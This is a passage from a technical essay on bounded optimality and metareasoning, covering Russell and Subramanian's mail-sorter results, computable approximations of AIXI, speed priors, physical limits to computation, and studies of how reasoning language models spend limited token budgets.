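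In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) proposed ranking programs instead. A designer controls the program, which generates the agent's actions and computations.

### From policies to programs

The model includes an architecture $M$, the machine that runs the agent's program. In each time step, $M$ takes the program, its memory contents and the latest percept, and returns new memory contents and an action. $M$ can execute only a finite number of instructions per step, so a program that has not finished computing may output a null action, and the agent does nothing in that step.

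The policy that a program produces on $M$ therefore includes the program's delays. Two programs that compute the same answers at different speeds produce different policies, because the slower one outputs more null actions. Russell and Subramanian call a policy feasible on $M$ if some program for $M$ produces it. Far fewer policies are feasible than computable, because a computable policy needs only a program that eventually reaches each answer.

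Let $\mathcal{L}_M$ be the set of all programs that $M$ can run, and let $\mathbf{E}$ be a set of environments in which each environment $E$ has probability $p(E)$. A program is boundedly optimal if it is

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} \sum_{E \in \mathbf{E}} p(E)\, V(l, M, E),$$

where $V(l, M, E)$ is the value that program $l$ achieves when $M$ runs it in $E$. The formula for a perfect agent is the same except that the maximum runs over all policies.

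Some program always meets this standard. Russell and Subramanian imagine a personal computer with 8 megabytes of memory that plays tournament chess against grandmasters. Eight megabytes is $2^{26}$ bits, so the machine can hold any one of $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. This number is finite, so at least one of the programs must have the best expected result. No program for this computer plays perfect chess, because searching every line of play to the end would take longer than the game's clock allows.

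Changing the candidates can also change which behaviour is optimal. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If the game is repeated a known number of times, constant defection is the only equilibrium for unbounded players. Russell and Subramanian cite Abraham Neyman's theorem that players with limited memory have an equilibrium in which they mostly cooperate, if each has fewer internal states than an exponential function of the number of rounds.

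### Four standards of rationality

Russell and Subramanian distinguish bounded optimality from three older standards, and a small example shows how they come apart. A machine reads the postcodes on letters and has 4 seconds for each one. A letter that it has not sorted by then counts as a failure. The engineer has four programs:

- Reader A takes 3 seconds and reads 70 per cent of letters correctly.
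- Reader B also takes 3 seconds and reads 65 per cent correctly. It copes with different handwriting, so at least one of the two readers is right about 90 per cent of letters.
- The inspector spends 2 seconds looking at the style of the handwriting and then runs whichever reader suits it.
- The thorough reader takes 10 seconds and reads 99 per cent correctly.

The table gives the share of letters that each program sorts correctly on the original machine and on two faster ones.

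| Program | Original machine | 1.5 times as fast | 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Reader B | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Inspector | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| Thorough reader | 0 | 0 | 99% |

A perfectly rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility at every instant, given what it has observed. It would choose the right bin as soon as the camera had scanned the letter, but no program does this because choosing takes time.

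A calculatively rational agent eventually returns the action that would have been right when it started thinking. The thorough reader comes close to this standard, but it fails on every letter on the original machine. Russell and Subramanian note that a calculatively rational chess program may take $10^{50}$ times too long to move.

For each decision, a metalevel rational agent carries out the best available combination of computation and action. On the original machine, it would run A on the letters that suit A and B on the letters that suit B, and sort 90 per cent of them in 3 seconds each. The engineer can't build this agent, because finding out which reader suits a letter takes another 2 seconds.

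Among the four programs, reader A is boundedly optimal on the original machine, the inspector on the machine that is 1.5 times as fast, and the thorough reader on the fastest. Someone who tried to speed up the most accurate design would be starting from the wrong program for the first two machines. Russell and Subramanian suspect that calculatively rational designs are generally poor starting points, but they say they haven't proved it.

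*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) gives a related reason not to picture a bounded agent as a slower copy of an ideal one. For any policy that is optimal without resource limits, there is an environment in which it stays optimal as the agent updates its picture of the world by Bayes' rule on its actions and observations alone. Policies that are optimal only under a resource limit don't always have this property, so a boundedly optimal program may contain nothing that works like a consistent set of beliefs.

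### Metareasoning and its regress

The inspector reasons about which reasoning to do, which is called metareasoning. The statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1971 that a rational agent should maximise expected utility after subtracting the costs of deliberation. Russell and Eric Wefald later made this precise with the value of computation. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, write it as

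$$\text{VOC}(c, b) = \mathbf{E}_{b'}\Big[\max_{a'} \mathbf{E}[U(a') \mid b'] - \max_{a} \mathbf{E}[U(a) \mid b]\Big] - \text{cost}(c).$$

Here $b$ is the agent's current belief state, $c$ is a computation it could perform, and $b'$ is the belief state it would have afterwards. The term in brackets is the gain in expected utility from choosing the best action after the computation instead of now.

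Suppose a sorter assigns a probability of 0.6 to a letter belonging in bin 7 and 0.4 to it belonging in bin 1. A correct choice is worth 1. Two more seconds of analysis would change the probability of bin 7 to either 0.9 or 0.3, with equal chances. At 0.9, the sorter would choose bin 7 and be right with probability 0.9. At 0.3, it would switch to bin 1 and be right with probability 0.7. The average is 0.8, up from 0.6, so the analysis is worth 0.2 before subtracting a penalty for the delay. The sorter should continue the analysis if the penalty is 0.05 per second, but choose bin 7 immediately if it is 0.15 per second.

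If the analysis moved the probability of bin 7 only to 0.7 or 0.5, the sorter would have no reason to switch bins either way. Its chance of being right would still average 0.6, so the analysis would be worthless even though it changed the sorter's beliefs.

This formula looks only one computation ahead, but some computations are useful only because they make later ones possible. *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes the full problem as a Markov decision process whose states are the agent's beliefs and whose actions are computations. A solution would specify exactly how long the agent should think and about what, but finding it is usually harder than making the original decision. To decide how much effort to put into this second level of reasoning, the agent would need a third, and the same problem would recur at every further level.

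Bounded optimality avoids the regress because it judges the whole program, including any metareasoning, by its results on $M$, and does not require the agent to justify each step of its thinking. In the table, the inspector's 2 seconds of metareasoning are worth the time on a machine 1.5 times as fast but severely hurt its results on the original. Good's standard matches bounded optimality only when the designer is building an agent for a single decision in a single situation.

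### The automated mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian's main example is also a mail sorter, and they prove which program is best for it. The sorter has a stock of decision procedures, such as neural networks of different sizes. Each has a running time $t_i$ and a quality $q_i$, the expected reward for acting on its recommendation. A program is a fixed sequence of procedures. The machine runs them in order, and when time is up it acts on the recommendation of the best procedure that has finished. The next letter starts a new episode that doesn't depend on the last one.

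With a known deadline, the best program is the single procedure of highest quality that finishes in time. If there is no deadline but each second reduces the value of the result by $c$, the best program is the single procedure with the highest $q_i - c\,t_i$. Sequences become useful when the deadline is random and the machine receives a signal when the deadline arrives. In the mail sorter, the signal is the arrival of the next letter.

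For a sequence of $m$ procedures in increasing order of quality, let $T_i$ be the time at which procedure $i$ finishes and let $P(t)$ be the probability that the deadline has arrived by time $t$. The value of the sequence is

$$V = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \big[P(T_{i+1}) - P(T_i)\big]\, q_i,$$

where $P(T_{m+1})$ counts as 1. Each procedure's quality is multiplied by the chance that the deadline falls after it finishes and before the next one does.

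Russell and Subramanian use three procedures, with qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and running times of 2, 5 and 7 seconds. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first 10 seconds. Running the first procedure and then the second gives finishing times of 2 and 7 seconds, and a value of $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. The second procedure alone finishes at 5 seconds and has the same value, $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, so running the first procedure beforehand gains nothing here. If the first procedure's quality were 0.3, the sequence would have a value of 0.30 and would beat every alternative. The third procedure is the most accurate, but its value alone is only 0.21 because the deadline usually arrives before it finishes.

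To find the best sequence in general, Russell and Subramanian first prove that some optimal sequence runs its procedures in order of increasing quality. The designer then has to choose only which procedures to include. With 40 procedures there are still about $10^{12}$ possible selections, but a table makes the search short. The entry $S(i, t)$ is the highest value of any sequence that ends with procedure $i$ at time $t$:

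$$S(i,t) = \max_{k < i} \big[S(k,\, t - t_i) + (q_i - q_k)(1 - P(t))\big].$$

Adding procedure $i$ raises the quality from $q_k$ to $q_i$, which helps only if the deadline falls after $t$. The number of steps needed to fill in the table is proportional to $n^2 L$, where $n$ is the number of procedures and $L$ is their total running time. With 40 procedures that take 1, 2, …, 40 seconds, $n^2 L$ is about 1.3 million.

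In the simulations, Russell and Subramanian assumed that a network running for $t$ seconds has an accuracy of $1 - e^{-0.9t}$, which is 59 per cent after one second and 99 per cent after five. They compared the optimal sequence with the best single network and with two rules of thumb, which choose a network that finishes before the next letter in 50 or 90 per cent of cases. All of them could send a letter to a reject bin, which took no time. The optimal sequence and the best single network both performed best at about six letters a minute, where the sequence did about 7 per cent better on the same hardware. When the letters arrived less regularly, the sequence performed about as well as before, but the best single network did worse.

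The seven per cent gain is modest and depends on an invented accuracy curve. The simulation uses no real handwriting. The more important result is the proof that no other sequence of these procedures does better on this machine.

The proof assumes that the designer knows each procedure's quality. Russell and Subramanian also consider procedures learned from examples. If each learned procedure's quality is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible for its running time, and each estimate of quality is within $\epsilon_q$ of the true value, the resulting program falls short of the optimum by at most $\epsilon + 2\epsilon_q$.

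### Programs that are optimal up to a constant factor

The exactly optimal program can change when the machine becomes slightly faster. Computer scientists avoid the same problem with ordinary algorithms by ignoring constant factors in running time. For example, they rank a sorting method whose running time grows as $n \log n$ above one whose time grows as $n^2$, and making either method 10 per cent faster does not change the ranking.

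Russell and Subramanian define asymptotic bounded optimality in the same spirit. Let $kM$ be the machine $M$ made $k$ times as fast, and let $V^*(l, M, n, \mathbf{E})$ be the lowest value that program $l$ achieves in any environment of complexity $n$. The program $l$ is asymptotically boundedly optimal if there are constants $k$ and $n_0$ such that, for every rival $l'$ and every $n > n_0$,

$$V^*(l, kM, n, \mathbf{E}) \ge V^*(l', M, n, \mathbf{E}).$$

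This means that a fixed increase in speed is enough to make the program as good as any rival running on the original machine, in every sufficiently complex environment. The same $k$ must work against all rivals. Ordinary optimal algorithms are a special case in which only the correctness of the answer and the time taken to produce it matter.

The slack makes it possible to build one program for many kinds of time pressure. Russell and Subramanian call a program universal if it is asymptotically boundedly optimal for every member of a family of tasks that differ only in how the value of an action depends on time. Their construction uses a method that Russell had developed with Shlomo Zilberstein. It runs the best program for a deadline of $\epsilon$, a time shorter than any useful program needs, then the best program for $2\epsilon$, then for $4\epsilon$, and keeps doubling.

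The universal program needs a machine four times as fast as one running the best program for a known deadline. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 1 second and the deadline turns out to be 5 seconds. The universal program has no component for exactly 5 seconds, so it relies on the one for 8 seconds, which is at least as good. Rounding up to the next power of two less than doubles the running time, and running the components for 1, 2 and 4 seconds first at most doubles it again. Together the components take up to 15 seconds, or 3.75 seconds on a machine four times as fast. If the components are optimal only up to a constant factor, the program needs a speedup of four times the largest of those factors.

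With the three procedures above, the universal program runs the quick procedure twice and then the 0.7 procedure. Its value depends heavily on the machine:

| Program | Original machine | 4 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Best program for that machine | 0.25 | 0.578 |
| Universal program | 0.16 | 0.553 |

On the original machine, not knowing the deadline in advance reduces the value by more than a third, because the deadline always comes before the 11 seconds the 0.7 procedure would need to finish. On the fast machine, it reduces the value by about 4 per cent. Russell and Subramanian report that a universal mail sorter beat the optimal sequences at every arrival rate they tried, but they ran the universal program at four times the speed, so the result confirms the theorem without showing how the program does at equal speed.

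A universal program also needs a way to determine when to stop. If there is a deadline, a signal at that time is enough. When running longer carries a steady penalty and nothing interrupts the program, the designer has to supply a target quality at which it stops, and the right target depends on the size of the penalty.

### Objections and replies

Bounded optimality guarantees that a best program exists but doesn't give a way to find it. The search is tractable for the mail sorter because its programs are short sequences of ready-made parts. Nobody can search the $2^{2^{26}}$ programs of the chess computer, and finding the best one could easily be harder than playing chess. The definition also ignores the designer's effort, so a program that took a thousand years to find counts the same as one that took an afternoon.

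Russell and Subramanian concede that strict bounded optimality is probably a difficult goal for larger sets of programs, and they expect good designs to be found largely through learning. Ignoring the designer's effort is reasonable when the design happens once, before the agent starts work. AIXI*tl*, by contrast, searches through programs during its own life. Ignoring that effort is much less reasonable for an agent that keeps learning and redesigning itself, because the search then uses the agent's own time. Russell and Subramanian treat this as an open question, but suggest that a program too small to hold one lasting solution would have to plan for a shorter horizon and rewrite itself as it became obsolete.

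*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) treats a learning agent as a fixed system with a changing store of programs, learned parameters, data and unfinished calculations. It counts reading observations, choosing computations and updating beliefs as part of the agent's work. For a given task, it measures the length of the shortest extra input that would let the agent reach a required performance within a given amount of work. A system that already contains a trained postcode reader might need only a line of instructions to sort mail in time, while an empty one would need the whole reader. On this account, the best use of the next second depends on what the agent has stored as well as on its hardware.

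The dependence on the machine and the environments is harder to remove. In the letter example, a 50 per cent increase in speed changed the best program. Russell and Subramanian speculate, without proof, that designs will be stable across a fairly wide range of machines, provided the machine is neither so small that every change matters nor so powerful that it can compute the ideal answer.

Universal programs remove the dependence on deadlines but not on the probabilities of the environments. A post office can measure how often letters arrive and what the handwriting looks like, but the designer of a general agent has no such statistics. Using a universal prior instead would bring back the dependence on the reference machine. The mail sorter's guarantees also assume that today's letters don't depend on how the machine sorted yesterday's. Russell and Subramanian admit that this assumption is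 too restrictive for agents whose learning affects what they meet later.

The most serious weakness of the asymptotic version may be that it ignores constant factors. The thorough reader in the first table sorts no letters on the original machine. Yet on a machine three times as fast, it does better than any of the four programs does on the original, so it meets the average-case form of the definition. Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with such a program unless $k$ were enormous. That is sensible in research, where a fast enough computer may be available next year, but it doesn't help a robot that has to brake now.

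### People and language models under a budget

Cognitive scientists use bounded optimality to study minds. In resource-rational analysis, the researcher assumes that a mind makes good use of limited time and memory, works out the best strategy under those limits, and compares it with what people do. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) explains that this approach includes a penalty for thinking in the agent's utility function, and that some AI safety proposals have adopted the idea because AI systems have to be aligned with people whose reasoning is limited. For example, a system that inferred preferences from moves alone would wrongly conclude that a chess player who overlooked a winning move wanted to lose.

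The limits can be specific. *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning* (2026) models human sequence learning as a search for a short program that reproduces the sequence. A memory limit penalises long programs, and a separate limit on computation restricts the random search for them. The learner may then settle on a short rule that gets the sequence slightly wrong. Almost any behaviour is optimal under some set of limits, so an explanation of this kind is convincing only if the limits are derived from something other than the behaviour itself.

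Language models are a convenient test because researchers can limit how much computation they use. A reasoning model writes out its working in small units of text called tokens before it answers, and each token takes computation. De Sabbata and colleagues trained small models to use these tokens sparingly. The reward for each chain of reasoning was the increase it produced in the log-probability of the correct answer, minus a penalty for every token. For each question they sampled four chains, kept those with above-average rewards and trained the model on them. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model then answered 63.5 per cent of questions correctly with an average of 146 tokens. A standard method that rewards only correct answers reached 61.9 per cent with 215 tokens. Training builds the metareasoning into the program, so the model doesn't have to calculate the value of each computation as it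 goes.

Without such training, models divide computation badly among several problems. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, gave seven reasoning models exams in which questions with different point values shared one token budget. The models mostly worked through the questions in the order presented, and a question's point value had almost no effect on how much effort they spent on it. In ten-question exams with random point values, the questions they worked on overlapped with those offering the most points per token no more than chance would predict. About a third of their tokens went to questions that the same model got wrong even when given a large budget for that question alone. In 20-question exams, all seven models scored lower, by an average of 5 points, than when each question had a separate session with an equal share of the budget. In five-question exams,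 they scored slightly higher on average with the shared budget.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *R^3-Bench*, found a similar gap in stronger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They recorded how often each model solved each problem at various budgets, then gave the model six problems to solve on one shared budget. They compared its result with that of the best division of the budget, calculated from these records. The best division did better in 71 of the 72 combinations of model, task and budget, and equally well in the other.

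This comparison sets a stricter standard than bounded optimality, because the ideal division relies on knowing in advance how each problem will go. It corresponds to metalevel rationality, which may be impossible for any program to achieve. A fairer test uses schedules that a machine could follow. Wang and colleagues tried several fixed schedules on three models that used tools under a tight budget, and at least one schedule beat the model's own choices in six of nine cases. In those six cases, a simple program existed that did better on the same budget. No schedule was best across all subjects, as expected if the best program depends on the environments.

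Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) reach the more favourable conclusion, in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, that resource rationality emerges by itself when models reason at length. Their models were trained without an explicit penalty for computation and had to find which two of several variables determined an outcome. With few variables, the models mostly tested every pair in turn. With more variables, they shifted toward eliminating many pairs at once, except on logical functions where each observation rules out little.

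The change of strategy is evidence that the models adapt their reasoning to the problem. But these models had no budget, and the costs that would make their choices optimal are inferred from the choices themselves. Fan et al. and Wang et al. fixed the budget beforehand, so their results bear more directly on bounded optimality. Even there, a token count is only a coarse proxy for computation (*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, 2026).

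## Computable versions of AIXI and the physical price of computation

To study bounded optimality, researchers start with a machine and look for its best program. They have also started with AIXI and simplified it until a computer could run it. How much they have to simplify it depends on how far it is from being computable.

### How uncomputable AIXI is

Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is not computable under any universal prior. Suppose some program could compute AIXI's actions. An environment could then run that program, give reward 0 as long as the agent's actions match the program's, and give reward 1 forever after the first deviation. AIXI would never deviate, so it would receive no reward, and its estimate of its future reward would fall toward 0. But this environment is computable and consistent with the whole history, so it keeps at least its prior weight $w$, and deviating always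 has an expected value of at least $w$. Once AIXI's estimate falls below $w$, deviating is better than following its policy, which contradicts the definition of AIXI as optimal.

How far AIXI is from being computable depends on the version. In the table, a second-level oracle solves the halting problem for machines that already have a halting oracle. Each entry is an upper bound on the difficulty.

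| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within $\varepsilon$ of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent for a known computable environment | Limit computable | Computable |
| AIXI with a finite lifetime, or with the repaired definition of value | Limit computable with a halting oracle | Limit computable |
| AIXI with an infinite future and the original definition | Limit computable with a second-level oracle | Limit computable with a halting oracle |

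Allowing a small error lowers the level in every row by one, because the agent no longer has to detect exact ties. The loss is small, since $\varepsilon$ can shrink toward zero over time at any computable rate.

Repairing the definition of value removes another level. Some programs in the universal prior stop producing percepts, and Hutter's original definition counts rewards only in futures that never end. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another gives 0.01 and the environment continues forever without further reward. The original definition favours the second action. Leike and Hutter count every reward when it arrives, so the calculation no longer depends on which futures go on forever.

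Even the approximate agent is uncomputable. For some reference machines, Leike and Hutter construct an environment in which one action gives a reward of 1/2 from then on, and the other gives 1 if a particular program halts and 0 if it doesn't. The prior gives this environment so much weight that a wrong choice lowers the agent's value by at least 1/8. An agent that is always within 1/9 of the best value would therefore solve the halting problem.

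### AIXI*tl*

Hutter first considers limiting the prior to environments that a short, fast program can compute. The resulting agent, given $2^l$ times as much computation time, is at least as good as any agent that plans by brute force in one such environment. This guarantee is weak, because a brute-force chess player with a reasonable amount of time plays very badly. AIXI*tl* instead compares whole agent programs, including ones that plan cleverly or reuse earlier work.

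In each cycle, every candidate program outputs an action and a rating, which is an estimate of its expected future reward under the universal prior. A bad program could give itself a huge rating, so Hutter admits only programs with a formal proof that their rating never exceeds the true expected reward. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Write out every string of $l_P$ bits and check whether it is a valid proof that some program never overrates itself. Keep each program that has such a proof.
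2. Discard the programs longer than $l$ bits.
3. In each cycle, run every remaining program for at most $t$ steps. Any program that hasn't finished gets a rating of 0.
4. Take the action with the highest rating, receive the next percept and go back to step 3.

Hutter calls this a "best vote" because the single highest rating decides the action, however many programs favour another one. Each cycle takes time on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$, or about $10^{36}$ steps per action when $l = 100$ and $t$ is a million steps. The first step takes time on the order of $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$, which is usually far longer because a proof about a program tends to be much longer than the program. For proofs of 1,000 bits, there are about $10^{301}$ strings to check.

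The theorem states that, after every history, AIXI*tl*'s rating is at least as high as that of any program within the limits that has a short enough proof. This guarantee covers provable ratings, and a program with a higher provable rating can still earn less reward. For example, if one program has an expected reward of 0.9 but a provable rating of only 0.2, and another has 0.3 for both, AIXI*tl* follows the second.

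Hutter acknowledges this gap. He doubts that a sophisticated program could produce good actions without somehow justifying them, but concedes that the justification may not translate into a provable number. The winning program can also change from cycle to cycle, so a new winner may have to continue a plan it didn't start, like a chess player who takes over someone else's game. Because the ratings estimate reward under the universal prior, they also depend on the reference machine, as AIXI does.

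Hutter's code-breaking example shows that AIXI's definition ignores computation time. Given an encrypted message and the public key, AIXI has almost nothing to learn, because a very short but extremely slow program can recover the message by factoring the key. AIXI*tl* would have to find the factors during its setup phase, and Hutter says no practical amount of setup time would be enough.

### The Gödel machine

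AIXI*tl* never changes its search procedure. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a machine that can replace its own. *Gödel Machines* describes the machine's initial software, which includes a proof searcher and axioms about the hardware, the software and a utility function. The machine rewrites any part of its code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. *2006* (2007), an overview of the history of AI, adds that a rewrite may even destroy the proof searcher.

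A valid proof has to show that making a rewrite now has higher expected utility than continuing to search for a better one, which is why Schmidhuber calls such rewrites globally optimal. The machine can also remove large constant factors, such as AIXI*tl*'s $2^l$, if it can prove that doing so is useful.

*New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* argues that if no provably useful rewrite exists, humans will not find one either. That is true of provably useful rewrites, but engineers often adopt an improvement because it did well in tests. A Gödel machine cannot adopt an improvement unless its usefulness follows from the machine's axioms.

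### The speed prior

Solomonoff's prior ignores running time, whereas a speed prior reduces the weight of slow programs. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, define one as

$$S_{Kt}(x) = \sum_{p \to x} \frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)},$$

where the sum covers the programs $p$ that output $x$, and $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps $p$ takes to do so. Doubling the running time reduces the weight as much as adding one bit to the program. A 100-bit program that takes $2^{30}$ steps therefore has the same weight as a 120-bit program that takes $2^{10}$. In Schmidhuber's original speed prior from 2002, length counts double, so the shorter program would have about a million times the weight of the longer one.

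Filan and colleagues show that their prior still predicts well if the source of the data can be computed quickly. When a deterministic polynomial-time program generates the sequence, the number of errors grows only logarithmically with its length. For random sequences whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time, the extra loss over $n$ symbols grows no faster than $\sqrt{n \log n}$. Schmidhuber's prior has a similar guarantee for the first kind of sequence, but its performance on random ones is an open question.

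Both priors are computable, but not in polynomial time. The known methods take exponential time for Schmidhuber's prior and doubly exponential time for the newer one, which has the broader guarantee. Genewein and colleagues think versions of AIXI with a speed prior are still impractical.

A speed prior also assumes that the world is probably fast to compute. Hutter mentions the chemistry of biomolecules as an environment that is hard to compute. If the true hypothesis is slow to compute, a speed prior gives it little weight, even though the chemistry itself uses none of the agent's computation.

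### Monte Carlo AIXI

In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) gave up universality and built an agent that ran on a workstation. They replaced the universal prior with a mixture of decision trees that predict the next bit from, in most tests, up to 96 recent bits. This prior penalises large trees, much as the universal prior penalises long programs (*Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation*, 2010). An efficient algorithm computes the average over all the trees exactly, without listing them.

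The agent plans by sampling possible futures, taking more samples of promising actions. In the version of the video game Pacman used to test it, the encoding allows $2^{26}$ combinations of action and percept at each step. An exhaustive search four steps ahead would consider about $2 \times 10^{31}$ futures, but the agent sampled 500 while learning.

The nine test domains, small by today's standards, were two mazes, a 4×4 grid, two games with a tiger behind a door, tic-tac-toe, rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent, a three-card form of poker, and Pacman with a restricted view. The agent came close to optimal play on all but Pacman, after 2,500 to 5 million cycles of experience and with 0.1 to 12.6 seconds of search per action. It matched or beat two other learning algorithms wherever Veness and colleagues compared them.

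Planning several steps ahead mattered most in the harder tiger game, where the agent can locate the tiger only while sitting down but has to stand up to open a door. The agent averaged 3.97 points per cycle. A simpler planner with the same model averaged −0.97. It compared first actions and continued each simulation at random. In Pacman, which has about $10^{60}$ states, the agent learned to avoid walls, find food and flee from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

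Veness and colleagues name two main limitations. The trees can't handle real images or sound. The agent also had only enough computation to plan a few steps ahead, so it couldn't weigh the long-term benefits of exploring as AIXI does, and they made it take random actions while it learned. They argue that the agent is self-optimising in trap-free environments where the next percept depends only on recent history, but they admit that the argument isn't completely rigorous.

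### The physical limits

The laws of physics limit what any agent can compute. *Hempel's dilemma and the physics of computation* gives Landauer's limit, the least heat a computer must produce when it erases a bit, as $kT \ln 2$, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the temperature. At room temperature this is about $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. If each of AIXI*tl*'s $10^{36}$ steps erased one bit, a single action would use at least as much energy as a 100-megawatt power station generates in about 11 months. Computers that never erase information could in principle avoid this heat.

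Bremermann's limit concerns speed. It combines Einstein's relation between mass and energy with quantum uncertainty to give a maximum of $c^2/h \approx 1.36 \times 10^{50}$ bits per second for each kilogram of computer. Consider a computer with the mass of the Earth that has run at this rate for the age of the universe, about $4.35 \times 10^{17}$ seconds. It has processed

$$1.36 \times 10^{50} \times 5.97 \times 10^{24} \times 4.35 \times 10^{17} \approx 3.5 \times 10^{92} \approx 2^{307.4}$$

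bits. If checking a program took only one bit operation, the computer could have gone through all programs of 307 bits, which is about 38 characters of text. At a million operations per program, it could have covered only 287 bits. A computer a billion times as heavy would add about 30 bits. The energy limit is even tighter if each check erases one bit at room temperature, because converting the whole mass of the Earth into energy would pay for all programs of only 206 bits.

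These figures depend on how physicists count operations. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Seth Lloyd analyses an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. *Is the Universe roughly-tuned for computing?* (2015) gives its capacity as about $5.4 \times 10^{50}$ operations per second on about $10^{31}$ bits. This rate is four times Bremermann's and would add only two bits to the length of the programs. Some later theoretical work describes quantum computations that need arbitrarily little energy per step, so Bremermann's figure may not be an absolute ceiling.

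The Bekenstein bound limits how much information a region can hold, given its size and energy. For a one-litre sphere with a mass of one kilogram, the limit is about $1.6 \times 10^{42}$ bits, far above the laptop's $10^{31}$. Both figures are finite, so a physical agent can't store the infinite list of hypotheses that AIXI averages over.

*Probing the Planck scale with quantum computation* (2026) points out that the speed of light limits a computer's cycle time, since signals have to cross the machine. Light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond and takes about 43 milliseconds to cross the Earth. An Earth-sized computer could therefore combine results from opposite sides only about 23 times a second. Genewein and colleagues add that a faster computer doesn't speed up experiments that have to be done in the real world.

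These limits rule out exhaustive search, but we can infer little from them about methods that exploit the structure of a problem. Complexity theory, which studies how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size, is more relevant to such methods, although Genewein and colleagues note that its bounds often concern only the worst case. Some of its hardness arguments relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT requires exponential time. In October 2026 an OpenAI system refuted the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, and Anthropic posted its own refutation the same month. Any argument that used the hypothesis to show that planning or learning must take exponential time has lost that support, but Leike and Hutter's results about AIXI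 are unaffected because they never depended on it.

### Charging for departures from a default policy

AIXI*tl* and the speed prior limit or penalise running time. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, instead charge an agent for departing from a default policy. The agent starts with default probabilities $p_0(x)$ for its actions and chooses new probabilities $p(x)$ to maximise

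$$\mathbf{E}_{p}[U] - \frac{1}{\beta}\, D(p \,\|\, p_0), \qquad D(p \,\|\, p_0) = \mathbf{E}_{p}\big[\ln p(x) - \ln p_0(x)\big].$$

The first term is the expected utility under the new probabilities. $D$ is the relative entropy between the new and default policies, which is zero when they are identical, and $1/\beta$ is the utility subtracted per unit of $D$. The solution multiplies each default probability by $e^{\beta U(x)}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1.

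Suppose a robot's default is to turn left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2. Turning left is worth 0 and right is worth 1. With $\beta = 1$, the weights are 0.8 for left and $0.2 \times e \approx 0.544$ for right, so the robot should turn right with probability $0.544/1.344 \approx 0.40$. The table, which uses natural logarithms, gives the results for other values of $\beta$.

| $\beta$ | Probability of right | Expected utility | Charge | Net value |
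|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| Very large | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With $\beta = 4$, always turning right would have an expected utility of 1 but a charge of 0.40, so its net value would be slightly lower, at 0.60.

The logarithm comes from physics. Using a piston to push a single gas molecule into a part of its box where it already had probability $p$ of being takes at least $-kT \ln p$ of work, which for $p = 1/2$ is Landauer's limit. Ortega and Braun also show that a penalty must be logarithmic if it depends only on probability, adds up over successive steps and is higher for less likely outcomes.

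They compare $\beta$ to the number of draws from an urn of numbered balls when the player keeps the highest number so far. More draws give a better result, but each extra draw helps less. In their example with numbers from 1 to 10 and a penalty of 0.02 per draw, the best stopping point is about 35 draws. The player avoids the regress of metareasoning because it needs no theory about how long to think. It searches until its resources run out, and an observer can describe the result with $\beta$.

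The same formula can express caution about the environment. For uncertain outcomes, a $\beta$ near zero gives the ordinary average, and a very negative $\beta$ gives the worst case. If the two playgrounds are equally likely, always climbing has an average value of 0.167. With $\beta = -10$ its value is 0.066, slightly more than the 0.063 from resting. With $\beta = -20$ it is 0.035, so resting is better.

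Relative entropy doesn't measure how hard an action is to find, which is the weakness of the approach. If a chess player's default is to choose each of 30 legal moves with equal probability, the relative entropy of settling on one is at most 4.9 bits, whether the right move is obvious or takes an hour to find. Ortega and Braun leave the relation to running time and memory for future work. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) allows other measures of processing and calls the agents that make the best trade-off "bounded-optimal". This is a looser sense of the term than Russell and Subramanian's, because the formula doesn't include a machine or a program.

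### Pretraining as approximate universal prediction

The strongest predictors today are large neural networks, which their developers didn't derive from AIXI. But Genewein and colleagues argue that pretraining, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of data, is a resource-bounded approximation of universal prediction. If a model gives probability $q$ to the token that actually comes next, its loss is $-\log_2 q$ bits. The total loss is roughly the number of bits the model would need to encode the data, so a model with a lower loss compresses it better.

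Training a network to predict sequences from many sources favors Bayesian prediction. Suppose half the training sequences come from a fair coin and half from a coin that always lands heads. After three heads, the probability that the sequence came from the second coin is 8/9, so the best prediction for another head is $8/9 + 1/18 \approx 0.94$. A network with the lowest possible loss must output this number, even without being given a list of the coins. With a broad enough range of data and a large enough network, the same process could in principle approach Solomonoff's predictor.

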